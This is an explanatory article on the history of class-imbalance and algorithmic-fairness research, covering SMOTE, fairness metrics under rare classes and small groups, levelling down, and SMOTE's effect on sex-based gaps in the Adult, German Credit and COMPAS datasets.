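SMOTE followed in 2002. *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets II* (Japkowicz, 2003) announced a second workshop for 21 August 2003 in Washington, linked to two large conferences, ICML (on machine learning) and KDD (on data mining). One of the organisers was Nitesh Chawla, SMOTE's first author, who then worked for the bank CIBC. Another organiser worked for America Online.

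In June 2004, a journal of the KDD community published a special issue on class imbalance. Its contents list (dblp, *SIGKDD Explorations, Volume 6*, 2004) includes papers on fraud detection and on "small disjuncts", the parts of a model that cover only a few training examples. Small disjuncts often correspond to rare cases within a class. High-earning women in the Adult dataset could be such a case, so the field already had a concept close to that of a small cell. But researchers identified rare cases by their features, not by protected group membership.

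The datasets used to study class imbalance often had no people in them. Each example represents a person in only two of the nine datasets in the SMOTE article, Adult and a diabetes dataset. The others contain speech sounds, chemical compounds, patches of land, possible oil slicks, samples from mammograms and parts of a crushed can.

Even when they used the Adult dataset, Chawla and colleagues were interested in the rare class, not in sex or race. Plain SMOTE interpolates between numbers, so they ran it on only the dataset's six continuous features, which would have left out sex and race. They also ran SMOTE-NC, a variant that handles categorical features, but it treats sex as just one of fourteen features.

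### Fairness research grew out of discrimination law

In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) followed civil rights law in defining discrimination as treating people unfairly or unequally because they belong to a category or a minority, without regard to individual merit. They studied rules that a program extracts from a database, such as a rule that customers with certain features are bad credit risks, and analysed when a lender who followed such rules would be discriminating.

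Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini also analysed redlining, in which a lender turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods and so excludes many members of a minority. In the longer journal version, they name laws that such rules could break, including the US Fair Housing Act.

Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011) extended their earlier papers on how to train a classifier on data that contain unlawful discrimination. They cite laws from Australia, the United States and the European Union, including a March 2011 ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had more accidents. They conclude that if historical data contain discrimination, it is "simply illegal to use traditional classifiers" that ignore it.

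They measure discrimination by how far decisions depart from demographic parity. In their example, employers accept four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants, so the discrimination is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points.

Lawyers took part in fairness research from early on. *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011) set out a research agenda, and five of its twelve authors were affiliated with a law faculty or law institute. The paper called discrimination and privacy "two sides of the same coin", a phrase Dablain and colleagues used eleven years later for unfairness and class imbalance. None of the agenda's ten questions concerns how many examples a class or group has.

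In 2012, Dwork and colleagues proposed what became the leading definition of individual fairness. From 2014, researchers held workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning (FAT/ML), and by 2019 the subject had its own conference.

The dispute over COMPAS brought algorithmic fairness to a wider public in May 2016, but it gave fairness researchers little reason to study class imbalance, since neither outcome was rare. That August, Hajian, Bonchi and Castillo (2016) taught a tutorial on fairness, *Algorithmic Bias*, at KDD. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity later that year.

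### How good is the evidence of a gap?

Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues (2021) write in *Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* that there has "traditionally been a disconnect" between research on class imbalance and research on fairness, and that researchers had only recently begun to look at them together.

Methods in each area tend to leave out the other area's problem. LDAM, one of the leading methods for class imbalance, trains a model to keep a larger margin for rarer classes but ignores the groups within each class. Methods for reducing bias usually do not deal with class imbalance explicitly.

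Dablain and colleagues write that several works on fairness do "not explicitly take into account the relative sizes" of classes and groups. Their three examples are a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues, a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues and a 2017 paper by Zafar and colleagues. Brzezinski and colleagues make the same criticism in almost the same words, but they write that fairness studies "usually" have this problem, not just "several" of them. They cite Dablain and colleagues in the next sentence, so the two statements should probably count as one observation.

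None of these researchers supports the claim with a count of papers or citations. Each team also had some reason to describe the gap as wide, because its own work was meant to help fill it.

Some fairness researchers did consider the size of groups. Hardt and colleagues discussed a lender with little data on one group. By 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues had made a group's share of the data central to their theory of unfairness, and Chen and colleagues had measured how far additional data could narrow a gap between groups.

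Fairness researchers paid less attention to class imbalance, particularly in combination with group size, but they did not overlook it entirely. For example, the 2021 survey by Le Quy and colleagues reports a class ratio for the fairness datasets it covers.

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2018 review of imbalanced learning that marked SMOTE's fifteenth anniversary. The review listed the open challenges as small disjuncts, noise, overlap between classes, changes in the data over time or between settings, large numbers of features, real-time processing and very large datasets. It did not list fairness between groups, although the COMPAS dispute had taken place two years earlier.

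Citation data are harder to interpret. Intharah and colleagues counted 34,416 works that cited the SMOTE article by 10 November 2026. An automatic classifier had tagged 2,408 of them, or 7%, as relevant to the United Nations goal of reducing inequalities. The tag covers much more than algorithmic fairness, and the researchers do not say what those works do with SMOTE, so the figure may not indicate contact between the fields. A better test would count how often the main papers in each field cite the other field, year by year.

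### Different motives and different ideas of bias

Researchers in the two fields had different goals for their models. Chawla and colleagues objected to plain accuracy because missing an abnormal case is often much worse than a false alarm. An engineer detecting oil slicks, for example, can decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional slick found. Kamiran and Calders were dealing with a legal ban on discrimination, which applies even if obeying it makes the model less accurate.

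One of their examples shows how much these aims can differ. A bank cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage if the applicant lost their job. If such help is more common in one ethnic group than in another, using ethnicity as a substitute for this information would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but it would still be illegal. More data on the smaller group would not solve this problem, because the model would only learn the forbidden pattern more precisely.

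Different motives are the best-supported explanation, because researchers in both areas stated their motives in print. It is plausible, though still an inference, that this difference kept the areas apart. A researcher worried about unlawful decisions has good reason to work with lawyers and privacy experts, but less obvious reason to read papers on detecting oil slicks.

Dablain and colleagues point to different views of where bias comes from. They say fairness researchers attribute it to the information a model uses, such as a person's race, while imbalance researchers attribute it to unequal numbers of examples. In slides for a university course, Asudeh (2020) similarly distinguished bias in the columns of a dataset, where features are correlated with a sensitive attribute, from bias in the rows, where there are too few examples from a minority group.

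This contrast only partly describes the early fairness papers. Pedreschi and colleagues had already shown in 2008 that removing sensitive information does not remove discrimination. Kamiran and Calders removed columns only as a baseline, and two of their other methods changed the number or weight of the examples in each combination of group and label.

The two fields may have differed more in how far they trusted the labels. Prejudice does not affect whether a dark patch at sea is oil, so imbalance researchers could mostly take their labels as true and look for ways to learn more from the rare examples. In one of Kamiran and Calders' scenarios, the labels record whom companies hired, and the companies had favoured white men for senior posts. Duplicating the records of people they hired would only repeat that preference. Dablain and colleagues can treat both problems with a single oversampling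 method partly because they assume the labels are correct and unbiased.

No one in either field seems to have offered this explanation for the separation, but it fits the methods. For example, Kamiran and Calders were willing to change some people's labels because they considered the recorded decisions discriminatory.

### Metrics, conferences and missing group labels

The fields also measured success differently. Imbalance researchers used metrics such as the AUC, or the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes. These metrics pool everyone in the dataset, so a model can score well and still perform poorly for one demographic group. Kamiran and Calders' measure compares groups but does not show whether the model finds the rare class.

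They also set aside the cases that interested imbalance researchers. When they justified the measure, they assumed that there were enough data and that no proportion was extreme. A bank's dataset with 1% fraud, or a dataset with a few dozen members of a minority, would not meet those conditions.

The two areas use different metrics, but this looks more like a result of their separation than a cause of it. Nearly all of these metrics are calculated from the confusion matrix. Equal opportunity, for example, compares recall between groups, and recall was already a common measure for rare classes when Chawla and colleagues introduced SMOTE. Once fairness researchers began comparing error rates instead of rates of positive decisions, the two sets of metrics became quite similar.

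Separate conferences and datasets explain even less, at least for the early years. The second workshop on imbalanced data was linked to KDD in 2003. *Discrimination Discovery*, a lecture by the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, lists KDD as the venue of the 2008 paper on discrimination, and the 2016 tutorial was also there. Anyone who attended KDD regularly could have heard about both subjects.

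At least one researcher worked in both areas, but this was not enough to connect the two problems. Stan Matwin, of the University of Ottawa, had studied oil spills with Miroslav Kubat and Robert Holte, and he helped organise the AAAI workshop in 2000. In 2011 he co-wrote the agenda on fairness and privacy, which does not mention class imbalance.

Both fields also used the Adult dataset, and the German credit dataset, which Pedreschi and colleagues used in 2008, has unequal classes too. The fields also had the machine-learning program Weka in common. Intharah and colleagues note that SMOTE was available early in Weka, and Kamiran and Calders built their methods into a modified version of it.

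Datasets for training classifiers always record the class but often not the group, such as sex or race, which probably kept many imbalance researchers from noticing unfairness. Data on oil slicks and chemical compounds had no such groups to record. Missing group data can't fully explain the separation, though, because the Adult dataset included sex and race from the start, and researchers still took years to study rare classes and rare groups in it together.

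Timing may have been just as important. Imbalanced learning had eight years between the AAAI workshop and the 2008 paper to settle on its problems and methods, and there was hardly any computer science literature on discrimination to respond to. Brzezinski and colleagues write that awareness of fairness in machine learning has developed only in the last few years. The separation in the early 2000s therefore needs no special explanation, but it is harder to explain why it continued after 2016, when fairness had become a prominent subject and many of its datasets were visibly imbalanced. By then, differences in training and reading habits may have kept the fields apart, although nobody has tested this.

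### Researchers who worked on both problems early

Brzezinski and colleagues list Kamiran and Calders among the works that connect fairness with class imbalance. The techniques certainly match. Chawla and colleagues' review of earlier research, published in 2002, describes close relatives of three methods that Kamiran and Calders used nine years later:

| Technique | Purpose in imbalanced learning | Purpose for Kamiran and Calders |
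|---|---|---|
| Changing labels | To steer the model away from the most costly errors | To remove the difference in positive rates between groups |
| Weighting examples | To make errors on some examples more costly than on others | To remove the association between class and group |
| Resampling near the decision boundary | To give the model more of the rare-class examples that are hardest to place | To remove the same association while changing mostly borderline cases |

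These similarities do not establish that one field borrowed from the other, and the aims were different. Kamiran and Calders' paper shares methods with imbalanced learning but does not try to correct class imbalance. Its weights make class and group independent without making the rare class any more common. On the Adult dataset, the total weight of high-earning women would rise from 1,769 to about 3,874, while high earners as a whole would still make up 23.9% of the data.

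Vasileios Iosifidis and Eirini Ntoutsi did address class imbalance and fairness together. Their 2019 method, AdaFair, is designed to achieve both equalized odds and high balanced accuracy. It uses boosting, which trains a series of simple models and gives more weight to the examples that earlier models got wrong. Brzezinski and colleagues describe a related method by the same pair for data that arrive continuously. That method monitors the imbalance ratio, adjusts the weights of new examples as the ratio changes, and moves the decision threshold to meet a chosen fairness measure.

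Later papers also combined work on class imbalance and fairness. In 2021, Subramanian and colleagues adapted LDAM, the margin method for rare classes, to account for groups as well. They cite a 2020 paper by Yan and colleagues for the finding that class imbalance often makes unfairness worse. Also in 2021, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed resampling by protected attribute to reduce bias. Ferrari and Bacciu designed a training loss that covers both fairness and class imbalance, and Deng and colleagues designed one with margins that depend on how rare each class is.

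Some of the later efforts came from imbalance specialists who had moved towards fairness. Chawla, the first author of SMOTE, co-wrote the paper with Dablain and colleagues, which proposes a version of oversampling that balances both classes and groups at once. Jerzy Stefanowski, one of Brzezinski's co-authors, had earlier studied which rare-class examples are hardest to learn.

Both papers discuss regulation near the beginning. Dablain and colleagues mention the European Union's proposed AI law and the equal protection clause of the US Constitution, and Brzezinski and colleagues mention the EU proposal and a UNESCO recommendation on the ethics of AI. Imbalance researchers had taken up the legal concerns that started fairness research. This fits the idea that different motives were part of the reason for the separation, but it is weak evidence because almost everyone in machine learning was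 hearing about regulation by then.

### How far had the gap closed by 2026?

The gap between the two areas has narrowed considerably among researchers who develop methods. In 2023, Yang and colleagues published a formula that covers both class imbalance and group imbalance. Brzezinski and colleagues studied how fairness measures behave at different class and group ratios in 2024, and Yalcin and colleagues examined fairness in heavily imbalanced bank data in 2025.

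The main line of work on SMOTE has changed less. Intharah and colleagues compared 37 methods of the SMOTE family and found that all of them vary the same six decisions:

- which rare-class examples to start from
- how many synthetic examples to make from each
- which neighbour to pair an example with
- where to put the new example
- what to discard afterwards
- whether to run the method once or repeatedly during training

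None of these decisions, as defined, refers to a protected group. A developer could add group information, for instance by choosing only neighbours of the same sex, but the usual design does not include it.

This matters more than it did in 2002, because developers now often use SMOTE on data about people. Intharah and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of 14,738 records that appeared to apply existing resampling methods to a practical problem. Of the 300, 289 were real applications, and 106 of those were medical. In 137 of the 289 (47%), the model was meant to inform a decision about a person, such as a patient, a borrower or a student.

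The sample overrepresents older papers, since a third of it came from the years up to 2020, when such applications were much less common. The share is only a rough guide to the whole collection, but it suggests that thousands of papers have used these methods for decisions about people.

Few researchers have checked what oversampling does to the differences between groups. Intharah and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for studies that compared models trained with and without oversampling and measured a possible harm. They also accepted studies of leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data and makes a model look better than it is. Of the 27 studies they found, 14 measured whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, 8 measured leakage, and 5 measured differences between groups.

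All five were in health care, as expected from a medical database, and there may be more in other fields. But five is still few, because health is the largest area outside computer science in which researchers cite SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues conclude that the effect of oversampling on fairness between demographic groups is "not settled".

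## Does class imbalance distort the measurement of fairness?

Class imbalance can make a fair model look unfair, and it can also hide unfairness. When positives are rare, equal opportunity is measured on so few people that chance alone can produce a large gap between groups. Accuracy and demographic parity are measured on everyone, so they vary less by chance, but they can show little gap even when a model severely mistreats the few positives in one group. Unequal base rates cause a different problem, which a larger test set does not fix.

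### How a fair model can show a 26-point gap

Suppose a test set has 1,000 people, 2% of whom are positives, and a minority group makes up 10% of the set. If both groups have the same base rate, the majority has 18 positives and the minority has two. A model's measured true positive rate for the minority can then only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

If the model really finds 80% of positives in each group, the true gap is zero. But it will find both of the minority's positives 64% of the time, one 32% of the time and neither 4% of the time. The measured gap will therefore average about 26 points, and it will exceed five points in about 99% of such test sets. If the 100 minority members are a random sample, there is also a 13% chance that none of them is a positive, which leaves the minority's rate undefined.

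The usual formula for the typical error of a gap is:

standard error = √[ TPR₁ × (1 − TPR₁) / P₁ + TPR₂ × (1 − TPR₂) / P₂ ]

P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of actual positives in each group. Here the standard error is √(0.16/2 + 0.16/18), or 30 percentage points. For false positive rates, the formula uses the numbers of actual negatives instead, and the minority group has 98. If both groups have a false positive rate of 10%, the standard error of that gap is only 3.2 points. Equalized odds compares both true and false positive rates, so this test set measures the false positive gap about nine times as precisely as the true positive gap.

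Detecting a gap of five points takes far more data. By the usual standard (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap), telling a rate of 80% from one of 75% requires:

7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 positives in each group

At a base rate of 2%, that means testing about 55,000 people from each group. A random sample in which the minority makes up 10% would need about 645 positive cases from the minority, and so about 322,000 people in total.

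Even the Adult dataset is small by this standard. A test set made from a third of it contains about 590 high-earning women. If a model correctly identifies 60% of high-earning men and 45% of high-earning women, the standard error of that 15-point gap is 2.2 points. A gap that large would be easy to detect, but a test set of this size would detect a five-point gap only about three times in five.

### Better intervals for small groups

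The formula fails when a group has very few positives, which is when an auditor most needs it. If a model finds both of two positives, the estimated rate is 1, and 1 × (1 − 1) / 2 is zero, so the formula implies no uncertainty in a rate that is very uncertain. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the Adult dataset, a group of two girls under 18 whose race the census recorded as "Other". The standard 95% interval for their demographic parity gap runs from −20.4 to −19.2 points, while a Bayesian interval with no strong prior assumption about the rates runs from −19.0 to 48.8.

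Bootstrapping, which redraws the test set many times and recomputes the gap each time, gave the same falsely narrow interval as the formula. Redrawing two people who received the same prediction only repeats that prediction, so the interval can't account for the possibility that a third person might have received a different one.

*meval* (2025) describes a toolbox with other remedies. For simple rates, it uses the Wilson interval, which runs from 34% to 100% when a model finds both of only two positives. For measures that need examples of both classes, such as the AUC, it stratifies the bootstrap so that fewer resamples leave the measure undefined.

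Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence, even with better intervals. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model gives 90% of people a negative prediction, a group whose members all get negative predictions needs at least 35 people for the difference to be statistically significant. This is because 35 people treated like everyone else would all get negative predictions with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%. By the same reasoning, the minimum rises to about 183 people if 98% of predictions are negative. A model could give every member of a smaller group a negative prediction and still pass the test, so a non-significant result is not evidence of fairness.

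A fixed threshold, such as flagging every gap above ten points, does no better. In 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, it would have flagged one small group roughly half the time. On the Adult data, it would have missed a smaller but statistically clear gap for a large group.

In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) propose a rule that considers uncertainty and the number of positives in the subgroup as well as the size of the gap. In 38 audits of benchmark data, a rule based on the gap alone would have led to correcting the model 32 times. Under their rule, 8 of those 32 cases would lead to correction, 20 to collecting more data and 4 to monitoring. In simulations, their rule reduced false alarms from 37.4% to 3.7% and missed bias from 16.1% to 4.8%.

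The rule did worse when real bias was rare. Its calibrated version then had a decision cost 54.5% above that of the best available rule, because it waited too long to act. Fan and Wang suggest that such cases may need pooled data, deliberate sampling of the small group or precautionary action. Asking for more evidence helps keep a developer from reacting to noise, but if the gap is real, the delay harms the group.

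Worst-group measures can also suggest that a model serves one group badly when it doesn't, because they take the lowest of several noisy numbers. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 12 groups of 161 people, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 75%. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, audited models on US census data, divided people by race and sex, and left out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Even so, a different group came out worst in 58% of comparisons between reruns that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sampled rows.

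### Which fairness measures are stable?

Brzezinski and colleagues asked how six fairness measures behave as the shares of positives and of protected-group members change. Three are demographic parity (which they call statistical parity), equal opportunity and predictive parity (which they call positive predictive parity). The other three compare accuracy (accuracy equality), false positive rates (predictive equality) and the share of negative predictions that are correct (negative predictive parity). Each measure is the protected group's rate minus the other group's, so it lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means perfect fairness.

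They began with arithmetic instead of models. Two groups have two confusion matrices, with eight counts in all, and there are 553,270,671 ways to divide 56 people among eight counts. The researchers generated every one and computed all six measures for each. They then sorted the results by the share of positives (which they call the imbalance ratio) and the share of people in the protected group, and checked eight properties:

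| Property | Accuracy equality, statistical parity | Equal opportunity, predictive equality | Positive and negative predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution at any share of positives | No | No | No |
| Same distribution at any group share | No | Yes, apart from undefined values | No |
| Always many possible values | Yes | No | No |
| Favours neither group | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same if the classes swap shares | Yes | No | No |
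| Same if the groups swap shares | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearly constant chance of perfect fairness | Yes | No | No |
| When it is undefined | Only if a group is absent | At extreme group shares; also with few positives (equal opportunity) or few negatives (predictive equality) | At extreme group shares |

At the lowest share of positives, 1 in 28, there are only two positives. If each group has one, equal opportunity can only be −1, 0 or 1, and half of the possible outcomes count as perfectly fair.

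The researchers then trained six kinds of classifier on subsets of Adult with 1,100 people each. In one set of experiments, they varied the share of high earners from 1% to 99%, with equal numbers of men and women and the same base rate for both. In the other, they varied the share of women and kept the classes equal in size. They repeated each experiment 50 times, training on 67% of the people and testing on the rest.

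Accuracy equality and statistical parity gave the steadiest results. Equal opportunity became erratic when high earners were rare, and predictive equality became erratic when low earners were rare. The two forms of predictive parity were the least stable. They depend on how many people the model labels positive (or negative), and that number can be close to zero even when the class itself is not that small.

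The share of women mattered much less, but small groups are still hard to measure. When women were 1% of a subset, a test set would have held about four women, two of them high earners. By the standard-error formula, two positives are too few for a precise estimate, whether they are few because the positive class is rare or because the group is small.

### Why a stable measure can miss the harm

Brzezinski and colleagues conclude that accuracy equality and statistical parity are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. They are right that these measures are stable, but a measure can be stable because it barely responds to the rare class. If 2% of each sex are positives, and a model finds every positive man and no positive woman, with no false alarms, then men and women differ by only two points in both accuracy and the rate of positive predictions. Only equal opportunity shows a large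 gap, of 100 points, because it compares the share of actual positives that the model finds in each sex.

A gap between groups can be small because the model misses nearly every positive. Their own random forest found 83.1% of high earners when the classes were equal, 30.0% when high earners were 10% of the data and 2.9% when they were 1%.

Counting every possible confusion matrix also means treating them all as equally likely, which they are not. A trained classifier is unlikely to be wrong about nearly everyone, or to have success with men that is unrelated to its success with women. The researchers call equal likelihood a strong assumption, but they argue that any alternative would require more assumptions, that standards for an acceptable model differ between applications, and that models working on changing data do go through periods when most of their predictions are wrong.

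The objection affects some of their results more than others. The counts alone determine how many values a measure can take and when it is undefined. But the chance of perfect fairness depends heavily on the assumption, so an auditor can't use it to estimate how often a real model will seem fair by accident. The researchers also acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often values are undefined or perfectly fair.

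The study kept the size of the data fixed, so it cannot separate the effect of a low share of positives from the effect of a low number of them. With ten million people and 1% positives, equal opportunity would be measured on 100,000 positives and could be very precise. An auditor should therefore count the positives in each group before choosing a measure and, if possible, collect more data before giving up on equal opportunity.

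### Unequal base rates separate the measures

No amount of data removes the effect of unequal base rates. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in two groups, and 30% of one group but only 10% of the other are positives. Among 1,000 people from each group:

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 10% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 240 | 80 | – |
| False positives | 70 | 90 | – |
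| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% | 2 points |
| Share with a positive prediction | 31% | 17% | 14 points |
| Precision (share of positive predictions that are right) | 77% | 47% | 30 points |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly but badly violates predictive parity. In the group with the lower base rate, more than half of those it labels positive are negative, simply because that group has a larger share of negatives to mislabel.

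The rarity of positives changes how large these gaps look. When both groups have the same error rates, the gap in positive prediction rates (the demographic parity gap) is the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 points. If the base rates were 3% and 1%, one would still be three times the other, and precision would be 20% and 7%, but the gap would be only 1.4 points. A fixed limit on the demographic parity gap is therefore much easier to meet when positives are rare.

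A developer could try to equalise precision instead. By Chouldechova's identity, the second group would need a false positive rate of 2.6% to reach a precision of 77% at the same true positive rate. Negatives in the first group would then be almost four times as likely to be falsely flagged as those in the second. Researchers call this conflict between equal precision and equal error rates an impossibility result.

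Class imbalance accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates in the COMPAS dispute. If precision and true positive rates had been equal for Black and white defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have made false positives about 1.6 times as common among Black defendants who did not reoffend as among white defendants who did not. The actual ratio was close to two, partly because the true positive rate was also higher for Black defendants.

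The choice of measure depends on how wrong predictions affect people. Chouldechova considers a policy in which defendants classified as high-risk receive the maximum penalty and everyone else receives the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. This difference can remain even when precision is equal across groups.

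### Putting accuracy and fairness in one score

Since a useless model can satisfy most fairness measures, Dablain and colleagues combined fairness with balanced accuracy in a score they call Fair Utility:

Fair Utility = balanced accuracy × [1 − ½ × (|TPR gap| + |FPR gap|)]

Labelling everyone in the Adult dataset a low earner gives a balanced accuracy of 50% and no gaps between groups, so it scores 0.50. A support vector machine trained on the unmodified data scored 0.57.

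But the score can rank a useless model above a working one. With Disparate Impact Remover, a method that alters features to make groups harder to tell apart, the same kind of model had a balanced accuracy of 72.6%. Its true positive rates differed between groups by 61 percentage points and its false positive rates by 27, so its Fair Utility was 0.40, below the 0.50 for predicting nothing.

The formula also sets a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness that a developer may not want. A model with 80% balanced accuracy and an average gap of 25 points scores 0.60, as does one with 60% balanced accuracy and no gap. Which is better depends on how much harm the errors do and who suffers it. The score also doesn't show which group is worse off, because it uses absolute values.

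Sampling error also lowers the score, because the score penalizes chance gaps regardless of which group they favor. In the example with two minority positives, these gaps would reduce a perfectly fair model's Fair Utility by about 14% on average. A single score makes methods easy to rank, but readers need the separate rates to know why one method ranked higher.

### Levelling down

A gap can close because the better-served group is served worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down when the loss to one group doesn't help the other. The table uses the Adult counts and the invented model from earlier, with false positive rates held constant.

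| | Men found | Women found | TPR gap | High earners found | Fair Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 6,747 | 0.667 |
| Raise women's rate | 60% | 60% | 0 | 7,012 | 0.735 |
| Lower men's rate | 45% | 45% | 0 | 5,259 | 0.663 |

By equal opportunity, the last two rows are equally fair. Fair Utility scores raising the women's rate higher than levelling down. But it gives the levelled-down model almost the same score as the original, even though the levelled-down model misses 1,488 more men and finds no more women.

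Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine an equivalent case in cancer screening, where a system misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can lower the threshold for classifying Black patients as high-risk and accept more false alarms, until it considers the loss of accuracy too great. If a gap remains, the hospital can still close it by relabelling some high-risk white patients as low-risk, but this would lead to deaths without saving anyone.

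Developers can arrive at this result without intending it. Equal opportunity requires two rates to match but does not set their level, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of those, so the way to close the gap with the least loss of accuracy is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a standard fairness toolkit on Adult, it closed the gaps this way for all three fairness measures they tried.

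Class imbalance probably makes this worse when developers choose by plain accuracy, because lowering a group's true positive rate reduces accuracy very little when positives are rare.

Evidence from other methods supports the same conclusion. Tomar tested a method that satisfies equalized odds by giving each group its own thresholds. It reduced accuracy by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-served combination of race and sex. Some of this loss came from a change in how many people were labelled positive overall, and balanced accuracy fell by less, 5.7 and 3.2 points respectively. The method can only reach error rates that are attainable for every group, so the group that is hardest to predict limits all the others.

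*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem in three classification tasks. Models trained with a penalty on unfairness could still have improved for one group without getting worse for any other. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group. None of the methods in that study used held-out data to set error rates, and a gap between groups that closes on training data may reopen on new data.

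Deployed systems can also improve on fairness metrics while reaching fewer people. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined the system Meta built to comply with a legal settlement on discrimination in ads. The system improved the settlement's fairness metrics, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to keep the total number of views from falling.

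A college with a fixed number of advising appointments can give more to a worse-served group only by giving fewer to a better-served one. This isn't levelling down, because one group gains what the other loses, and it may be fair. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to adjust predictions of student success at a college in Ontario, using 168,550 student records. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off because they used group size to decide who was disadvantaged, and size is a poor guide to how well a model serves a group.

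Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality between groups with a minimum rate, such as requiring the model to find at least 60% of the positives in every group. A developer cannot meet this minimum by making predictions worse for a group that is already above it. A minimum can also be easier to check than a small gap between groups. If a model finds 20 of a group's 25 positives, the Wilson interval for its true positive rate starts at 61%, just above the minimum. If 2% of people are positives and the group makes up 10% of the population, a random sample of about 12,500 people would contain 25 positives from that group. Detecting a five-point gap would require 322,000 people.

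## Does correcting class imbalance make a model fairer?

Correcting class imbalance usually helps a model find more of the rare class, but it does not reliably make the model fairer. On the Adult dataset, it widens the gap between men and women. This happens mainly because methods such as SMOTE raise the odds of the rare class by the same factor in every group. Base rates that differed before the correction still differ afterwards, often by more percentage points.

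### SMOTE on three datasets

Dablain and colleagues trained support vector machines and logistic regressions on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS, with sex as the protected feature. They trained each model on the original data and again after using SMOTE to make the classes equal in size. They used five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the data into fifths, training on four and testing on the other, repeating this for each fifth, and averaging the results. The average odds gap in the table is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

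| Dataset | Model | Balanced accuracy, before → after SMOTE | Average odds gap in points, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Support vector machine | 70.5% → 80.4% | 18.9 → 30.9 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 67.7% → 76.0% | 19.6 → 32.4 |
| German Credit | Support vector machine | 64.9% → 70.6% | 10.5 → 5.0 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 64.7% → 71.6% | 8.9 → 6.6 |
| COMPAS | Support vector machine | 66.4% → 67.0% | 20.2 → 21.8 |
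| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 66.5% → 67.3% | 21.3 → 22.7 |

SMOTE raised balanced accuracy on all three datasets, but the gap between the sexes grew a lot on Adult, shrank on German Credit and barely moved on COMPAS. The German Credit result is the least certain because that dataset has only 1,000 people, 109 of them women with bad credit. The standard error of an average odds gap is roughly 3.4 points, so some of the decrease in the gap could be chance.

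Dablain and colleagues also report a measure they call "Equal Odds". Their formula for it adds the true positive and false positive gaps, but the numbers fit only if it is the true positive gap alone. For the uncorrected support vector machine on Adult, Equal Odds is 31.1 points and the false positive gap is 6.7. The mean of the two is 18.9, which is the average odds gap they report.

### Why the gap grew on Adult

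Of the 25,468 synthetic high earners that SMOTE adds to the full Adult dataset, about 21,600 come from men's records and 3,900 from women's. High earners become 3.18 times as numerous within each sex, so the odds of being a high earner also rise by a factor of 3.18:

- men: 0.436 × 3.18 = 1.39, a base rate of 58%
- women: 0.123 × 3.18 = 0.39, a base rate of 28%

Correcting the class imbalance has widened the difference between the base rates from 19 to 30 percentage points. It has also made the group imbalance worse, reducing women's share of the data from 33% to 27%.

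The ratio of men's odds to women's odds is 3.56 both before and after balancing the classes. But the same odds ratio produces a larger gap in percentage points when the rates lie on either side of 50% than when both are low. For an odds ratio r, the largest possible gap is (√r − 1) / (√r + 1), which is 30.7 points here. Balancing brings the gap in the Adult dataset almost exactly to that maximum.

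The same calculation for all three datasets shows why Adult stands out:

| Dataset | Rare class | Odds multiplied by | Base rates (men, women) before | Base rates after | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | High earners | 3.18 | 30.4%, 10.9% | 58.1%, 28.1% | 19.5 → 30.0 |
| German Credit | Bad risks | 2.33 | 27.7%, 35.2% | 47.2%, 55.9% | 7.5 → 8.7 |
| COMPAS | Reoffenders | 1.22 | 47.3%, 35.7% | 52.3%, 40.4% | 11.6 → 11.9 |

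COMPAS has nearly even classes, so there was little imbalance to correct. The calculation does not explain why the measured gap fell on German Credit, but it suggests that SMOTE was unlikely to widen it much.

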